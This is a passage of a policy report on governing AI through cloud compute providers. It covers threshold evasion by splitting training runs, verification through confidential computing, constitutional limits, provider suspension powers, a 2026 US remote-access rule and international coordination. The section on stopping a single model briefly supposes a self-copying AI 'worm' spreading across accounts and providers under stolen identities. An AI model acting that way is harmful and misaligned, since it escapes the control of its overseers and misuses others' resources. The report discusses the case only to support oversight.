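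Under that assumption, a developer who wants to keep every part below the threshold needs more providers than the size of the run divided by the threshold. A run of 10^27 operations would need more than ten providers to stay below 10^26 at each. The earlier 60,000-chip run uses 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so two would be enough. The argument therefore works well against a developer trying to leap far ahead, but poorly against one whose run is only slightly over the threshold.

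Even in the two-provider case, each half would need about 30,000 chips for 90 days and use several times as much compute as training GPT-4 did. Both providers would therefore have to check the customer's identity under the lower threshold that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, but neither could tell from its own records that the other half existed.

Dividing a run used to be very difficult technically, because the chips had to exchange data constantly over fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes newer methods that need much less communication and have made training over the internet possible. It concludes that structuring has become significantly more feasible, although it is uncertain how likely developers are to try it. It also predicts that detection will be difficult unless providers share information.

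Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*. They propose a detection method based on what they consider realistic assumptions about cloud providers, and find that it works against a range of possible adversaries. Fist was also a lead author of the 2024 report. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the method depends on each provider being able to classify the workloads on its own chips.

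### Checking training data and evaluations

Some rules depend on facts that usage data cannot show. Executive Order 14110, for example, set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but training on genomes can use the same number of chips for the same time as training on novels. Likewise, a safety evaluation looks much like any other inference. To check such details, a provider would have to see the customer's code or data, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable as a general practice.

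"Governing Through the Cloud" suggests confidential computing as an alternative. The customer runs its workload in a protected part of the chip that the provider cannot see into. The hardware produces a signed record identifying the code that ran there, and the customer can have that code report a particular result, such as the model's score on an evaluation. The provider or regulator checks the signature and learns the result without seeing the model. Nvidia's H100 and recent data center processors from AMD and Intel support confidential computing.

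The signature shows that certain code ran on genuine hardware. Someone still has to confirm that the code performs the right test and that the model tested is the one the developer later releases. Proving that a developer did *not* use a dataset is harder, because the proof must cover the whole training run. In 2024 these techniques had not yet been proven in commercial use, and one method for verifying training data required the developer to share sensitive information with the verifier.

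Later proposals would build more of the checking into hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips with built-in meters for compute accounting, whose reports would be harder to forge than ordinary software records. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that countries could verify compliance with AI rules in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would require special verification hardware in data centers and a separate facility, trusted by all sides, to run confidential checks.

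### Constitutional limits on access

A US law that forced providers to inspect customers' code or data could face a constitutional challenge. Lu (2025) sets out two main objections in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*.

The first comes from the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable government searches. A private company can become an agent of the government if it conducts a search mainly to help officials. Lu argues that this could happen to providers ordered to inspect encrypted data, because they designed their services to avoid seeing it and would have no business reason to look. Customers could then argue that encryption gave them a reasonable expectation of privacy. Courts have not settled this question for data in the cloud, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption does not create such an expectation.

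Lu also objects that the First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak. Some courts have treated encryption software as speech, and Lu argues that an order to write decryption tools would make providers express a view on privacy that contradicts their promises to customers. A similar dispute arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock an iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved the dispute.

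"Governing Through the Cloud" relies on usage data to account for compute, which avoids most of the legal objections. Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a company, such as the telephone numbers they dial. Lu expects courts to treat records of compute purchases and usage the same way. Courts also tend to allow laws that require companies to disclose plain facts, if the burden is reasonable. The number of chips a customer rented and the hours it used them should qualify.

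Classification is less clearly safe, because detailed measurements can reveal much more than a bill does. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover models' designs and weights, and users' text. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected location records held by phone companies, partly because they revealed so much about people's lives. A customer could make a similar argument about fine-grained chip data. Providers could reduce this risk by collecting only coarse measurements, such as the once-a-second readings that Rahman and Tajdari used.

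A report that a customer is "probably training" is also a judgment, and the First Amendment may protect judgments more than plain facts. Lu raises this concern about the January 2024 federal proposal, which would have required providers to judge whether a model could assist cyberattacks, perhaps without being able to see the model.

Lu recommends limiting mandatory reports to objective usage data and using privacy-preserving technology for anything more detailed. This would make a law easier to defend in court, but Lu accepts that it would give regulators less of the information they need to judge whether a model is dangerous.

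## Refusing or cutting off compute, and supervising the providers

Compute providers already close accounts when customers fail to pay or break the terms of service. Heim and colleagues propose that providers use the same power to support regulation. A provider that found a violation would take "predefined actions", such as reporting the customer or restricting its access. Their examples include refusing compute to a developer without a required license and disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm.

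### Choosing a response

A provider has several options before it closes an account. The table lists them roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Response | When it might fit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer to explain | Usage does not match the stated project | Warns a customer that has something to hide |
| Limit the number of chips | The customer is near a threshold and has not completed its identity checks | Work continues on the chips it already has |
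| Pause the workload | There is strong evidence of an unreported training run | Expensive if the evidence is wrong |
| Refuse a new order | The customer lacks a license that the law requires | The customer can try another provider |
| Close the account | The provider has confirmed a serious violation, or the government orders it | Lawful work on the same account stops too |

The provider could also refer the case to a regulator at any of these stages. Referral makes most sense when the provider has reason for suspicion but cannot investigate further, because a regulator may be able to demand documents that the provider cannot.

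Automatic shutdowns would be hard to justify with current methods of classifying workloads. In the earlier illustration, half of the flagged workloads were false alarms even when the provider checked only frontier-scale clusters. The harm from a mistaken shutdown also depends on what the chips were doing. A training run can resume from its last checkpoint, so the developer mainly loses time. Pausing 38,000 chips for a day would waste about $1.8 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. If a provider interrupts inference, the service fails at once for everyone who relies on it. A provider could therefore reasonably pause training on weaker evidence than it would need to pause inference.

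A provider's contracts may let it suspend customers who break its own terms. To enforce public rules, it would need a law stating which violations justify which response and who can order that response. The law would also have to protect providers that follow such orders in good faith from lawsuits, as US law protects banks that report suspicious transactions. Regulators and providers would need a secure channel for urgent orders, since someone could forge a shutdown order to sabotage a developer. Customers would need a quick way to appeal, because few other firms could supply a cluster of the same size. In an emergency, the appeal could come after the suspension, but a regulator could hear the customer before ordering a permanent cutoff.

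Banks sometimes drop whole groups of lawful customers because checking them costs more than they bring in. Compute providers are unlikely to do this to a customer with a $50 million contract, but they might do it to a startup with foreign investors, especially if the law punished them for missing a violation but not for turning away a legitimate customer.

Lawmakers have drafted parts of this system. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a covered customer was using to train or run models. The January 2024 federal proposal would have let the Commerce Department bar or restrict accounts linked to malicious cyber activity, for particular foreign customers or whole countries. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. The Act places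 no matching duty on the company that rents out the hardware, although a separate directive, NIS2, sets cybersecurity duties for cloud and data center companies.

### Stopping a single model

A provider can close an account without knowing anything about the models on it. To stop only one model, it has to know which servers hold that model, which it normally cannot see. A company might run 20 models on the same cluster and move them between machines as demand changes. The provider could ask the customer to remove the model, but it would have to trust that the customer had done so.

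Checking a model's digital fingerprint would not solve the problem either. The fingerprint identifies only exact copies of the model's weights, and developers routinely change weights when they fine-tune a model for a new task. Confidential computing could help if the hardware ran only approved models, but someone would have to approve each new version.

The worm example is harder still, because a system that copies itself may be running on several accounts, at several providers, under stolen identities. Closing one account would remove only one copy, so the providers would need to share signs of infection quickly. They would probably also need help from the account holders to separate the worm from legitimate work.

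### The US rule on remote access

A US rule restricting who may use advanced American chips remotely took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment. Suppliers need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of compute to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The data center's location does not matter. The bureau will review applications case by case.

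This business is large. Megaspeed International, for example, equipped data centers in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers, this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to:

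12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100 chips

With the assumptions used earlier for large training runs, 90 days and 34% utilization, these chips would perform:

758 × (989 × 10^12) × 7,776,000 × 0.34 ≈ 2.0 × 10^24 operations

This is a fiftieth of the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110. A cluster of this size would need more than 12 years to reach 10^26, but it could still train a capable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 758 chips would take about five months to supply that many chip-hours. Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are newer, and about 330 of Nvidia's B200s would be enough.

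A data center can calculate TPP more easily than a total count of operations. TPP measures capacity, so nobody has to estimate utilization or add up months of use. The number format also makes little difference, because switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed but halves the bit length, and TPP multiplies the two.

The rule counts capacity at "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among connected buildings. But a customer could still stay under it by, for example, renting 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. It is also unclear whether an operator must add up what it sells to different Chinese customers, because the bureau's introduction refers to "an entity"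 in one place and "companies" in others. Morrison Foerster list the method of adding up capacity among the main issues for public comment.

### Existing data centers and the recommender exemption

The license requirement can also apply after the chips have arrived. If a data center later begins selling more than the threshold to a covered company, its owner or operator needs a license, even if it was not part of the original sale. Data centers therefore have to keep checking who owns their customers, since a Brazilian customer, for example, could become a covered company if a Chinese firm buys it.

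Data centers that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". A data center that plans to expand has a strong reason to comply because it will need more chips, but one that expects to run its current machines until they wear out has less reason to.

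Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The license requirement therefore depends on the type of workload. A Chinese retailer could use 2,000 H100s for product recommendations without triggering the requirement, but not for training a language model.

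The classifiers described earlier could not settle this question as they stand, because they separate training from inference or from other computing, and a recommender system needs both training and inference. Many recommenders keep very large lookup tables in memory, which might help identify them, but some have the same basic design as language models. The customer could also switch to different work after the data center's review. Unless data centers keep monitoring usage, they will rely on the customer's own description of its work.

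The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach restricted buyers. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the companies involved meet reporting requirements, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). American cloud companies can therefore expand in these five countries with less delay than local competitors.

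The rule's target is much narrower than the one Heim and colleagues proposed. The rule applies according to where a customer or its parent company is based, so an American developer can rent any amount of compute without becoming subject to the remote-access test. The 2024 report would apply enforcement to domestic developers too, based on what they do, such as training a large model without notifying the government. However, the rule covers much smaller customers, such as a company renting 800 H100s, which is far below the scale the report focused on.

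### Why the rule applies to chips

The government regulated the supply of chips because its authority over cloud services is uncertain. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this view in 2014. According to a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the new rule narrows this position without fully overturning it. The rule treats the remote service as a use of the chip and requires a license to supply chips for that use.

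This approach leaves a gap inside the United States. The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not appear to cover chips that never leave the United States. A Chinese company might need to use a licensed data center in Malaysia but not in Virginia.

The Remote Access Security Act could close a gap in the 2018 export control law, which does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The bill would extend export controls to a foreign person's use of controlled technology through a network. Officials could then regulate the service directly, without finding a shipment or transfer of chips.

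The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, which already had a similar Senate bill. CongressDocket's tracking page of the same name lists the last action as January 13, 2026. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

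Enforcement will also depend on the department that runs the system. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, although the bureau normally drafts such rules. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official at the Council on Foreign Relations, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the Commerce Department had resisted publishing the rule "to the bitter end". If he is right, a reluctant agency will decide which data centers get licenses.

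### When the provider has a stake in the developer

Some providers that would enforce these rules have invested in the developers they would check. Heim and colleagues point to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. A provider that cut off its partner would lose revenue and might reduce the value of its own investment.

A provider might also be too strict with a competitor. Google rents compute to Anthropic and develops rival models. A provider in this position could delay a competitor's training run by asking for more documents, and the competitor would struggle to prove bad faith. Reporting duties would also give providers a reason to collect more information about rivals. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that partnerships like Google's with Anthropic could already give cloud companies access to sensitive technical and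 business information about developers. A provider could keep its compliance staff separate from its AI teams, but outsiders would need some way to check that the separation worked.

A company that trains models in its own data centers has no outside customer to refuse and is unlikely to cut off its own flagship project, so the regulator would have to give orders to the company directly. Data center staff could still keep their own records of chip use, which the regulator could compare with the research team's reports. Two sets of records are harder to falsify than one, but the same executives control both teams.

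A regulator could check a provider's reported workloads against outside evidence, such as chip purchases and electricity bills. A cluster of 38,000 H100s needs roughly 50 megawatts, including cooling, and the utility has its own record of the supply. A large gap between the electricity used and the work reported would justify a visit. Inspectors could not tell from electricity records what the chips were computing, so they would also need access to logs and staff.

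Technicians and compliance staff may be the first to notice that a company has hidden a training run or ignored a warning. They need someone outside the company to report to and legal protection from retaliation. California's 2025 frontier AI law protects certain safety employees of developers, but staff at an independent compute provider would need separate protection.

Licensing would give a regulator power over the provider's business. Heim and colleagues mention chartering or registration as ways to enforce security rules, and compare them with the rule that only chartered institutions can take federally insured deposits. A regulator could require a similar license for operating frontier-scale clusters, and make it conditional on record keeping and enforcement. Withdrawing a license that covered all cloud services would harm hospitals, banks and government agencies that use the provider,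 so the threat would not be very credible. A license covering only the largest AI clusters would be easier to suspend.

"Governing Through the Cloud" predicts only a limited effect on competition, because its proposal covers few providers and only customers with very large workloads. This prediction is more convincing for customers than for providers. Amazon can spread the cost of a compliance department over a huge business, but a new cloud company might have to set one up to serve its first large AI developer. Licensing could therefore strengthen established providers such as Amazon, whose conflicts of interest it is meant to control.

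### If customers move abroad

A developer that loses access in one country can try to rent compute in another without moving its staff. Heim and colleagues accept that the success of their scheme "hinges on its multilateral adoption". They also warn that oversight could make American providers less attractive abroad, particularly to foreign governments that do not want US officials to access their records. Strict rules in one country might therefore reduce that country's share of the compute market and its ability to see what developers are doing.

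A frontier developer would have few other places to get compute, because only a few countries have large enough clusters. Most of the best chips also come from American companies, so the United States can influence data centers abroad through export licenses. This influence would weaken if other countries produced comparable chips in large numbers.

Governments could coordinate through a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. The task force sets standards, has experts from member countries assess other members, and publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. It can't fine those countries, but banks tend to examine business with them more closely, which makes that business slower and more expensive.

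A similar body for compute could agree on common thresholds and identity checks, then assess whether each country's providers followed them. It would have far fewer companies to examine. However, countries would have to admit foreign assessors to sensitive facilities, some of which may also do defense work. A country could also pass the required laws but enforce them poorly, a problem the task force has struggled with. Agreement might take years, and a threshold could be out of date before the first assessments finished.

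A club of countries could put more pressure on outsiders by tying access to chips to oversight. Robert Trager, who co-wrote the 2024 report, helped write a 2023 proposal for an international organization that would certify how well countries regulate civilian AI. Its members would restrict exports of specialized chips to uncertified countries, and imports from those countries of goods made with AI. Countries would then have a reason to join even if they saw little benefit in the safety rules.

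The United States came closest to such a system with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which divided the world into tiers with different access to advanced chips. Data center companies could obtain more chips by accepting security conditions. However, the US government set the tiers itself rather than basing them on standards agreed by the members. Industry and US partners and allies protested, according to Morrison Foerster. In May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

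The new rule keeps some pressure on other governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), Singapore's government said it does not condone companies using ties to the country to get around other countries' laws. It was also consulting affected companies about the cost to their business. The United States is asking Singapore to help enforce a policy that Singapore had no part in writing and that partly exempts American companies operating there. Governments in that position may cooperate as long as they need the chips, while looking for other suppliers.
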